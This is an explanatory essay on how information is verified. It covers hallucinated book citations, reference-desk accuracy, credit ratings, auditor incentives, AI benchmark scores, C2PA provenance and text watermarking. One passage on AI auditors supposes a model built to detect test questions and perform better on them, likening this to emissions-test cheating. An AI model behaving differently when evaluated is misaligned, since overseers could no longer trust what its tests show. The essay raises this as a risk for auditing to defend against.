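Librarians now regularly receive requests for works that do not exist. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and not checked. Readers then asked for the list's invented books, which it attributed to real authors, according to 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian quoted there, now routinely checks WorldCat, a shared catalogue of libraries' holdings. Slashdot's post of the same title adds that librarians surveyed by the Library Freedom Project said some readers became defensive when told that a recommended book did not exist.

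Librarians can rarely prove that a cited work doesn't exist. A Michigan librarian told Roth (2026) that she can say where a real article should appear and that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, she could assume that a cited work existed somewhere, even if it was hard to find. Checking these citations takes staff away from readers who need other help. A columnist for Information Today had expected the requests to decline as people learned about the problem, but reports that they keep coming.

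AI-written books pose the opposite problem. They exist, so an existence check would pass all of them. In February 2025, 404 Media reported that many were available through Hoopla, a service that offers subscribing libraries a large ready-made catalogue of e-books and charges them for each loan. Librarians hadn't selected these titles one by one. Keeping such books out depends on selection, which libraries with this kind of subscription largely leave to the supplier.

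Researchers have argued for decades about how accurate reference librarians are. In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure described a "55 percent rule". In the studies behind it, testers posed as readers and asked factual questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and librarians got roughly 55% right. In 2002 John Richardson and Matthew Saxton reported on thousands of questions that readers had put to public libraries in southern California. Expert judges decided that librarians had recommended an accurate source or search strategy about 90% of the time.

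The two figures measure different things. A librarian who directs a reader to the right statistical yearbook succeeds by the second standard, even if the reader leaves without the number. For checking claims, the second result is encouraging only if readers then consult the sources they are sent to. The older tests used short factual questions, many of which people now type into a search engine, so both figures provide little evidence of how reference desks perform today.

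AI systems have had trouble identifying a work from a vague description, a traditional reference task. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave 104 descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", to Claude Sonnet 4.5. With web search alone, it produced a perfect reference 28.2% of the time, and it sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names to common ones and made up page numbers. When it could search DBLP but had to write out the reference itself, 47.1% were perfect, and the errors were mostly missing details. When software copied the record from DBLP into the bibliography, 82.7% were perfect and none had corrupted details.

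These tests had no human comparison, and newer models may do better from web search. The gain from copying the record should last longer, because a model that never rewrites a reference can't alter it. But Claude chose the wrong paper in 15% to 19% of cases under all three methods, usually because the description fitted several papers. It couldn't ask questions, whereas a reference librarian would normally start by asking the reader what else they remembered.

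## Credit ratings, and rating the source instead of the claim

Credit rating agencies assess whoever stands behind a promise, usually a bond. A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or government in return for interest and repayment on fixed dates. The agency grades how likely the borrower is to pay, and many people can use that grade, including someone who buys the bond years later, without examining the borrower's accounts. By contrast, a catalogue record covers one book, and a fact-checker's verdict covers one claim.

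### How an agency rates a bond

The borrower, or issuer, usually asks for the rating and pays for it. It gives the agency its accounts, forecasts and loan contracts, some of them confidential. An analyst applies the agency's published method, which often includes a statistical model, and drafts a report. The issuer may see the draft, without the proposed grade, to correct factual errors. A committee of analysts then votes on the grade, and the agency publishes it with its reasons.

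S&P, one of the three largest agencies, has a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for default. Ratings of BBB and above count as "investment grade", and many pension funds and insurers prefer or are required to hold debt with these ratings. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments. One company's debts can have different ratings because junior lenders are repaid after senior ones in a bankruptcy.

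The agency then watches the issuer and raises or lowers the grade as the issuer's finances change. Agency policies typically require a review every year, and an agency should withdraw a rating if the issuer stops supplying figures, but practice can be looser. Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, found that a small agency had kept a rating after going three quarters without the figures it needed (SEC, 2025).

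Rating agencies don't audit the accounts they receive. Enron, an energy company that hid much of its debt, had an investment-grade rating until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

### How the grades compare with defaults

Rating agencies can check their own grades because borrowers eventually repay or default. Their analysts group all rated companies by their grade on 1 January and count how many default by the end of the year. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) covers every year from 1981 to 2024.

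| Grade | Average share defaulting within a year | Worst single year | Defaulted within five years of January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 of 8 |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% | 0 of 324 |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0 of 1,431 |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% | 10 of 1,823 |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% | 43 of 1,283 |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% | 222 of 2,056 |
| CCC and below | 26.12% | 49.46% | 151 of 236 |

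Average default rates rise with every step down the rating scale, but the rate at each step varies a lot from year to year. The default rate for B companies was 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. So an investor can learn from a B rating that a company is riskier than one rated BB, but not how likely it is to default next year. S&P describes its ratings as a ranking.

The Gini ratio is a common measure of how well credit ratings rank companies by their risk of default. It is 0 if the grades have no relation to who defaults, and 100% if every company that defaults had a lower grade than every company that survives. S&P's ratings average 82.9% one year ahead and 71.7% five years ahead.

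S&P is evaluating its own work here, but outsiders can count bankruptcies and missed payments. Distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets lenders to accept less than it promised, made up 59% of defaults in 2024. These would be harder for outsiders to check, because S&P has to judge whether each deal amounts to a default.

One failure is weak evidence that a rating agency grades too generously. Silicon Valley Bank had a BBB+ rating from S&P a year before it collapsed in March 2023. Companies with that rating have defaulted at an average rate of 0.11% a year, so about one in 900 should fail each year even if the grade is right. Only the default record of all the companies S&P rated BBB+ can show whether it was too generous.

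### One judgment, many decisions

At the end of 2023, the ten agencies registered with the SEC had 2,113,208 ratings outstanding and 5,460 analysts, including supervisors, or 387 ratings per analyst. An analyst working 1,800 hours a year would have less than five hours a year for each rating. This is possible partly because 76.8% of the ratings are on government securities. A single city can have many bonds outstanding, and one study of its finances is enough to rate most of them.

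Each rating then serves any number of users. American insurance regulators, for example, use ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against each bond. In the earlier formula, V × c ≤ K, the agency's V is the number of issuers and securities it rates, regardless of how many people rely on each rating.

A rating agency's mistakes spread as widely as its good judgments. The SEC describes a medium-sized agency that left out a required method when it rated one organization and didn't notice for about five years, even though several committees reviewed the rating during that time. The committees presumably worked from the same incomplete file. The risk is greater because the three largest agencies account for 94% of all outstanding ratings.

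The law limits the SEC's power to regulate the substance of credit ratings, so its examiners check procedures and conflicts of interest, and users have to judge the quality of the ratings. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners warned that its own rules could lead to "blind reliance" on ratings. It adopted a process for replacing a rating with its own assessment, so it will have to do some of the checking that the agencies had saved it.

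### Who pays for the grade

Until about 1970, investors bought the credit rating agencies' manuals, and issuers paid nothing. The agencies then began charging issuers, and a common explanation is that photocopiers had made the manuals too easy to share. Charging issuers solved that problem and lets the public see most ratings free, but it also made the agencies financially dependent on the organizations they grade.

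Issuers can gain from shopping for ratings even if every analyst is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a BBB, three agencies assess it independently, and each has a 20% chance of rating it too high by mistake. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An issuer that asks all three for a preliminary opinion and hires the most favorable gets an inflated rating about half the time.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest the money also influences the analysts. One compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that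 dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Regulation has reduced these conflicts but not removed them. In examinations the SEC reported in 2025, staff found that an analyst had voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The rating agency reported this itself, held a new vote and later dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior sales employee told an analyst that many ratings needed changing, and a committee met at short notice to change them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. Examiners thought another small agency's performance measures rewarded analysts for speed regardless of quality.

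Nobody knows how inflated grades are in markets where the ratings are private. The Financial Times describes a dispute over a 2024 study by the insurance commissioners' association. The study appeared to show that small agencies graded insurers' private loans more generously than large ones did, but the association withdrew it. Fitch, one of the three largest agencies, used the study to question the quality of smaller rivals' ratings, and Kroll, one of those rivals, accused Fitch of misleading the market. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because they don't see most of the ratings or the loans.

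### The mortgage securities of 2006

The most damaging failures came when agencies applied their usual letter grades to a new product. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors slices, or tranches, of the income. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and the top one last, so the top could be rated AAA even if the loans were poor. Banks then pooled leftover tranches into securities called collateralized debt obligations and had those rated too. Moody's, S&P's main rival, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

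The safety of a top tranche depends on whether the loans fail together. Suppose there are 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of that is about 0.08%. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each borrower has a 40% chance of defaulting in a slump and a one in fifteen chance in normal times. The average risk of a single loan is still 10%, but about 40 of the 100 will default in a slump, so the top tranche now has a 10% chance of losing money, more than a hundred times as high. An agency could therefore estimate every borrower's risk correctly and still badly underestimate the security's risk, and recent data, from years of rising house prices, contained little evidence of the danger.

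The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of those. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that issuers had shopped for the most lenient agency.

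A downgrade is a change of opinion, and many of these securities never defaulted. Even so, S&P Global reports that 3.49% of AAA tranches in deals of this general type have defaulted within five years, compared with 0.34% of AAA companies. The same rating therefore carried about ten times the risk on the tranches.

The agencies were also slow to revise their ratings. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, a Senate investigation found that Moody's and S&P knew in 2006 that high-risk mortgages were failing, but for another six months they gave investment grades to new securities tied to those mortgages. When they cut the grades in the summer of 2007, investors sold all at once.

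### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo and her colleagues tested a different way of paying checkers in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (under $500). This was less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

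The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical team repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
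- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the team's.

The team also visited a sample of plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. There, 29% of readings were false passes, where the auditor reported a level within the legal limit but the team found one above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

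Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. That makes it hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest firms. The researchers can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the result may not carry over to other industries or countries.

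In 2013 they knew of no country that had changed auditors' incentives so thoroughly. The United States considered doing so for credit ratings. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a 2011 call for comments on having someone other than the issuer assign the agency, and a 2012 report to Congress, but no such system followed. The fact-checkers who relied on Meta's money were in a somewhat better position than the Gujarat auditors, because they judged users' posts rather than Meta's own statements.

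The researchers in Gujarat could pay for accuracy only because another team could take a second measurement in the same chimney two weeks later.

### Ratings of publishers

Several organizations rate news sites much as credit agencies rate borrowers. The best known, the American company NewsGuard, employs journalists who score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. Not repeatedly publishing false content counts most, at 22 points. Other criteria include correcting errors, separating news from opinion, and disclosing who owns the site. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers and technology companies and doesn't charge the sites, so it avoids the conflict of interest that credit agencies have when issuers pay them. American conservatives have accused both NewsGuard and fact-checkers of political bias.

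In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. This agreement is evidence of a shared standard, but the experts may also share blind spots, and nobody checks the ratings against a count of each site's false statements.

Rating publishers takes very little time per article when publishers are large and stable. If a review takes 40 hours and the site publishes 50,000 articles a year, that is less than three seconds an article. If the same 50,000 articles came from 500 new sites with 100 articles each, reviewing every site would take 24 minutes an article. A company that defaults can't easily return to the bond market under a new name, but someone with a language model and a few dollars can open another news site.

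Lin and colleagues merged the six sets of ratings into one list of 11,520 sites, the largest available at the time. The French publication Next keeps a far longer list of AI-generated news sites, and it covers only sites in French. Raters can't keep up with such sites individually, so a rating system works better as a list of publishers that have earned some trust, with everything else treated as unknown. The drawback is that an honest new publisher at first looks the same as a fake one.

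Good newspapers still make mistakes, and poor sites copy correct stories, so even an accurate source rating mainly helps a reader decide which claims to check first.

### Scores for AI models

Independent testers now give AI models scores that look more like credit ratings, because each model answers the same questions and the tester knows the right answers. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which records how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

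It would be easy to read 59% as the share of the model's answers that are false, and the firm's own label, "hallucination rate", encourages this. To get that share, a reader also needs the accuracy. If a is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and g is its guessing rate on the rest, then

wrong share of answers given = g(1 − a) / [a + g(1 − a)]

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a hard set of questions correctly, but the first has a guessing rate of 59% and the second has a rate of 4%. Then 28% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with 2.6% of the second's. On an easier set where both get 95% right, the same guessing rates would make 3.0% and 0.2% of their answers wrong. So the guessing rate matters a great deal when comparing models, but it doesn't give the risk of error for anyone whose questions differ from the tester's.

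The average can also hide large differences within one person's questions. Suppose a model is right on 97% of 800 questions about well-documented subjects and 62% of 200 questions about obscure ones. Its overall score is 90%, so a reader who relies on that score when asking about an obscure subject expects an error rate of 10% and gets 38%. The mortgage securities had the same problem, because a grade that was reliable for companies meant a different level of risk for them.

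Scores also go out of date faster than bond ratings. Companies that S&P first rated BBB and that later defaulted did so after almost ten years on average, which gives the agency time to revise its ratings. Developers replace models within months, and a replacement can be worse on the point that matters to the user, as when the answers in Google's search summaries became harder to confirm from the links. Even one version can have several scores, because many models have different effort settings, and the October and November figures come from different settings.

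Developers have reason to tune their models to the test. Banks could run the agencies' published models on a planned mortgage deal and adjust the deal until the top tranche just qualified, much as the false readings in Gujarat lay just under the limit. An AI developer can train on questions that resemble a public benchmark, or advertise only its model's best score from a dozen tests. A tester can keep the questions secret and replace them often, but this takes continual work by people who know the right answers.

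### A calibration example

To help with single claims, a score would have to rate each claim. Suppose a service grades each statement in an AI answer. Grade A means that about 1% of such statements are false, grade B about 5%, and grade C about 20%. The service is well calibrated if the statements in each grade are false at about the stated rate. To test this, checkers draw 300 statements at random from each grade and verify them thoroughly.

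| Grade | Stated share false | Expected in 300 | Found in 300 | Measured share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3 | 12 | 4% |
| B | 5% | 15 | 18 | 6% |
| C | 20% | 60 | 54 | 18% |

The grades are in the right order, and chance could easily explain the small differences in grades B and C, but it can't reasonably explain the one in grade A. If the true rate were 1%, twelve or more false statements would turn up less than once in 10,000 such tests. A reader who stops checking grade A statements is taking four times the stated risk. The service could relabel the grade as 4% or make it harder to earn, and would then need a fresh sample to see whether the change had worked.

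A PolitiFact check takes roughly two working days, so those 900 verifications would occupy one person for about eight years. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one statement in 1,000 is false would require checking about 3,000 statements in a row without finding an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), or some 27 years of one person's work. S&P had 6,815 rated companies to score at the start of 2024, but nobody had to investigate the outcomes, because lenders notice when a borrower doesn't pay.

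No such moment settles whether a claim is true, and the checkers make mistakes too. If they wrongly call 2% of true statements false, a grade A category in which 1% of statements are false will seem to contain about 3% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02). On political claims, where careful fact-checkers often choose different labels, their disagreements would probably hide the difference between the top grades. Calibrating grades this way is realistic for dates, doses and quotations, but much less so for claims about causes or intentions.

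### Audits of AI developers

Lawmakers have started to require checks on AI companies themselves. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws are mainly about safety and include requirements to publish a plan for preventing serious harm and to report incidents. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its plan. Similarly, the SEC examines rating agencies' procedures but not the accuracy of their ratings, so a model from a company that passes its audit can still give someone the wrong drug dose.

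If developers choose and pay their auditors, as most companies do with accountants, they will have the same arrangement that produced 29% false passes in Gujarat. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors at random. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could do the work, because few people can evaluate an advanced model and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

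AI auditors, software that tests other AI systems, could help most with rechecking what has already been rated, which rating agencies do late or not at all. Full Fact did this by hand, but software could put thousands of questions to every major model each night, compare the replies with answers that people have established, and flag any new version that does worse. It would have to ask through ordinary accounts, because a developer could make its model detect an auditor's questions and perform better on them, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

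Catalini and colleagues expect a market for "liability-as-a-service", in which a firm insures the results of AI work and pays when they turn out wrong. Rating agencies have long resisted this role, arguing in American courts that their grades are opinions. An insurer would lose money by approving work too readily, whoever had paid for the check. It would also collect a record of its own errors, since customers who lost money would report it, much as unpaid lenders do. That record would cover only mistakes that cost someone a provable sum, so it would include a wrong tax calculation but almost certainly not an invented quotation in a school essay.

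## Provenance standards

A newspaper's good rating helps readers only if they know that an item came from that newspaper. Anyone can paste its logo onto an invented front page or credit its photographer with a picture from another war. Provenance standards address this problem by attaching signed records to files. These records authenticate a file but don't show that its content is true.

The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which is backed by Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and various newsrooms. Its records are called Content Credentials.

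### How a file gets its record

Suppose a press photographer takes the picture of the missile fragment outside the school with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera adds a record, called a manifest, to the image file in four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements, or "assertions", such as which model of camera took the picture and when.
2. It computes a hash of the image and stores that as another assertion. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula produces from any file. The common formula SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, and changing one pixel gives a completely different string.
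3. It computes a hash of each assertion and puts these hashes in a list. (The specification calls the list a "claim", which has nothing to do with claims in the ordinary sense.)
4. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, and adds a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the key's owner.

Signing relies on arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to undo. RSA, one of the methods the standard allows, works like this with tiny numbers. The private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign a list whose hash is 4, the camera raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

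4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ = 4,096, remainder 4

The result matches the hash, so the signature is good. If someone alters the list and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so it fails. A forger who wants a new signature needs the 7, which is easy to work out here because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and no practical method of factoring them is publicly known. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

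### How a viewer's software checks it

The manifest travels inside the file. An early version of the C2PA specification sets out the order of the checks. The software finds the newest manifest, checks the signature and its timestamp, and looks up whether the authority has withdrawn the certificate. It then recomputes the hash of every assertion, works through any older manifests, and finally recomputes the hash of the picture. If someone has changed the recorded time, that assertion no longer matches its entry in the list, and if someone has changed the picture, the last check fails. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the current form of the specification, gives the aim as making tampering evident, though the checks do not prevent it.

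A forger could pass these checks by signing a fake picture with a homemade certificate. The software therefore also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from a certificate authority on an approved trust list. One decision about a camera maker covers every picture its cameras sign, just as one rating of a publisher covers everything it publishes.

### Edits, and records that go missing

When a picture editor crops the photograph, its hash changes and the camera's manifest no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA writes a second manifest, which records the crop and the new hash and stores the camera's manifest inside it as an "ingredient". A viewer can follow the chain back to the camera. Software without C2PA support may leave the old manifest in place, which makes the check fail, or remove it. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest.

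The standard includes a way to recover a manifest after a platform strips it from a picture. Before publishing, a newsroom can store a copy of the manifest online under a reference number and hide that number in the pixels as a faint pattern, called a watermark. Software can later read the number from the picture and fetch the copy. Without a watermark, software can compute a "fingerprint", a compact description of how the picture looks, and search for the nearest match.

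Watermarks and fingerprints survive compression and moderate resizing, which an exact hash does not. But they match less strictly, so a picture with one altered digit on a road sign may still lead to the original's manifest, and somebody has to compare the two pictures. The method also depends on someone keeping the online copies available for years.

AI companies use watermarks for a simpler purpose, to mark a picture as made with their own tools. Google's SynthID is the best known. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Meta has its own watermark, called Content Seal.

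The broadcasters' union EBU (2026) reviewed the detectors that companies had released by the summer. It found that heavy compression or filters could defeat SynthID, and that the detector missed a Google AI picture photographed on a screen. Reuters found in July that Meta's tool failed to recognise some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal. OpenAI's detector also uses SynthID, but recognises only content from OpenAI's tools. A journalist with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several detectors, and if none finds a mark, the picture may still come from a program that doesn't add one.

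### Plain text

Text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it, and it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company adopted this year, a version of one Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would fit. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could write "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key.

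A simplified version shows how much depends on the text. For each word, the model draws two candidates, using its normal probabilities. The key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which works like a coin toss, and the model writes the one with the higher score. If the candidates differ, at least one of them scores 1 three times in four. If they are the same word, because only one word fits, the score is 1 half the time. When the candidates differ at a share q of the positions,

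average score = ½(1 − q) + ¾q = ½ + q/4

Text from any other writer scores ½ on average. Whoever holds the key adds up the scores and judges whether the total is too high to be due to chance.

| Text | Share of words with a choice (q) | Expected total if watermarked | Chance that other text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words of ordinary prose | 40% | 240 | About 4 in 100,000 |
| 25 words of ordinary prose | 40% | 15 | 21% |
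| 400 words of dense facts | 8% | 208 | About 23% |

DeepMind's method runs many such contests for every word, so it needs less text than this, but it is also weak on short or factual passages. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, in which only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia." The sentences a fact-checker most wants to trace, such as those that state a dose or a date, therefore carry the least watermark.

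A detected watermark means that Claude probably processed the text. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original. Light editing usually leaves the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that people have long used tools that strip marks to evade copyright claims.

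According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only selected organizations can use the text detector so far, including regulators, news media and fact-checkers. A platform that wanted to screen every post would need similar access to each AI company's detector. Detectors such as Pangram need no key because they look for typical AI phrasing.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows that the holder of a certain key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the manifest or the file since. The accuracy of the manifest's statements depends on the signer and the device. A camera pointed at a staged scene or a fake picture on a screen will still produce a validly signed photograph, because the camera did take it. A genuine picture can also mislead through its caption, which is usually on the web page or in the post, outside the signed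 file.

In September 2025 Nikon suspended the credential service for its Z6III camera and then withdrew the certificates it had issued. A photographer had shown that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image taken with a camera that didn't support C2PA. The cryptography worked as designed, but the signature was false about the image's origin. Withdrawing the certificates also removed the proof of origin from pictures that other owners had taken honestly, because viewers had no easy way to tell them from the falsely signed ones.

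### What a missing signature shows

A missing signature proves little about whether a picture is genuine as long as most genuine pictures lack one. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the body that sets technical standards for the news industry, found a signed manifest in 15 of the 6,845 images it had sampled by 1 July 2026 (0.22%), up from 0.09% in May.

Suppose half the pictures that reach a checker are fake, and no fake carries a trusted camera signature. If r is the share of genuine pictures that are signed, then

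chance that an unsigned picture is fake = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)]

If r, the share of genuine photos that still carry a signature, is 0.22%, a missing signature raises the chance that a photo is fake from 50% to 50.06%. If r were 95%, it would raise the chance to 95%. A missing signature could therefore become strong evidence, but only if nearly every honest photographer used the system and nearly every program kept the records intact.

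Until then, signatures could help people dismiss true reports. A politician caught in a genuine but unsigned photograph can cite the missing credential as a reason to doubt it. That would be another form of the liar's dividend, and it would hurt amateurs with old phones the most.

### Where the records get lost

Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organization that adopted C2PA early and had trouble at almost every stage. The program that brought photographs into its system stripped the manifests until the organization persuaded the vendor to fix it. Staff then had to retest the archive when its vendor moved to a cloud-based product. The manifests now survive inside the newsroom, but the publishing software doesn't support them and removes them before the photographs go online. Readers would still have to take the organization's word that it holds a complete record.

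Vendors have started to fill such gaps. *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (blooloop, 2026) describes a Norwegian company's image-archive product that supports the standard from capture to publication. But the newsroom would still receive unsigned pictures from freelancers and from witnesses who post on social media.

Social platforms routinely strip metadata, although verification experts have long asked them to keep it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real. The same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported a test of 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%.

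The results had improved by March 2026, when Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These were easy cases, since the tester used well-known tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and did not try to hide the material's origin.

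A label appears only if the AI tool writes the record, every program in between keeps it, the platform reads it, and the platform shows it. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, only 41% of AI pictures would be labelled. Indicator found faults at several of these steps. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its own image generator didn't seem to attach Content Credentials. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta AI used an older kind of metadata, which Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's leading figures, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

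TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Judging by Meta's record, a company on the committee won't necessarily apply the standard to its own products.

### People who need to stay anonymous

A signature proves where a file came from, which some people can't safely disclose. Signing a manifest doesn't hide its contents, so anyone who receives the file can read them. Schellmann and colleagues warn that a published manifest could reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source, and that authoritarian governments could use manifests to track journalists. Some news organizations deliberately send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support C2PA. Their pictures may be among the most important and most disputed, but they appear without credentials beside signed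 pictures of press conferences.

WITNESS, a human rights organization that supports rules on AI transparency, worked through seven ways people could abuse the system. Masnick (2026) quotes one, in which a documentary filmmaker who hasn't used AI at all uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs the program, and by default it adds these details to every file she exports. She later films corporate wrongdoing and sends the footage anonymously to investigative reporters, but her identity is still attached to it.

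C2PA doesn't require a file to carry a name. An optional addition, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, ties a file to a particular person or organization. The danger comes from software that turns such options on by default and from customers who make them compulsory. Removing the manifest before sending the footage would protect the filmmaker, but the reporters would then have to verify the footage by other means. A newsroom could check the full record privately and publish a shorter one under its own signature, but readers would again have to trust the newsroom.

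### What labels do to people's beliefs

Labels can make viewers' beliefs less accurate, because they tend to read a label about origin as a judgement on truth. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. But participants also became more inclined to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims with labelled AI pictures. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews several other studies that found one or both of these side effects, and some in which labels helped against misinformation. The size and even the direction of the net effect therefore seem to depend on the mix of posts.

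Viewers may trust a picture too much because it has no AI label. If a fifth of the pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those, 14% of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-made, so a missing label should make viewers only slightly less suspicious. Labelling every AI picture would still not address real photographs with false captions.

Text shows a similar effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article marked as AI-generated. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had little other effect. Schellmann and colleagues note that disclosing AI use generally lowers trust in news articles, though less for finance and sport than for politics. An honest newsroom therefore loses trust that a dishonest one keeps by not disclosing its AI use.

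Some researchers favour labels that warn about harm ("this may mislead") over labels that describe how someone made the item. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts in the experiments that *Unspectacular Feed* covers, but the harm warnings discouraged sharing more. However, somebody has to judge whether a post misleads, whereas software can add a label about origin automatically.

### What the law requires

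Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. People and organizations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, text is exempt from this disclosure rule if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

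Parliament and the member states postponed part of this shortly before it took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The change came into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and the grace period has now ended. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

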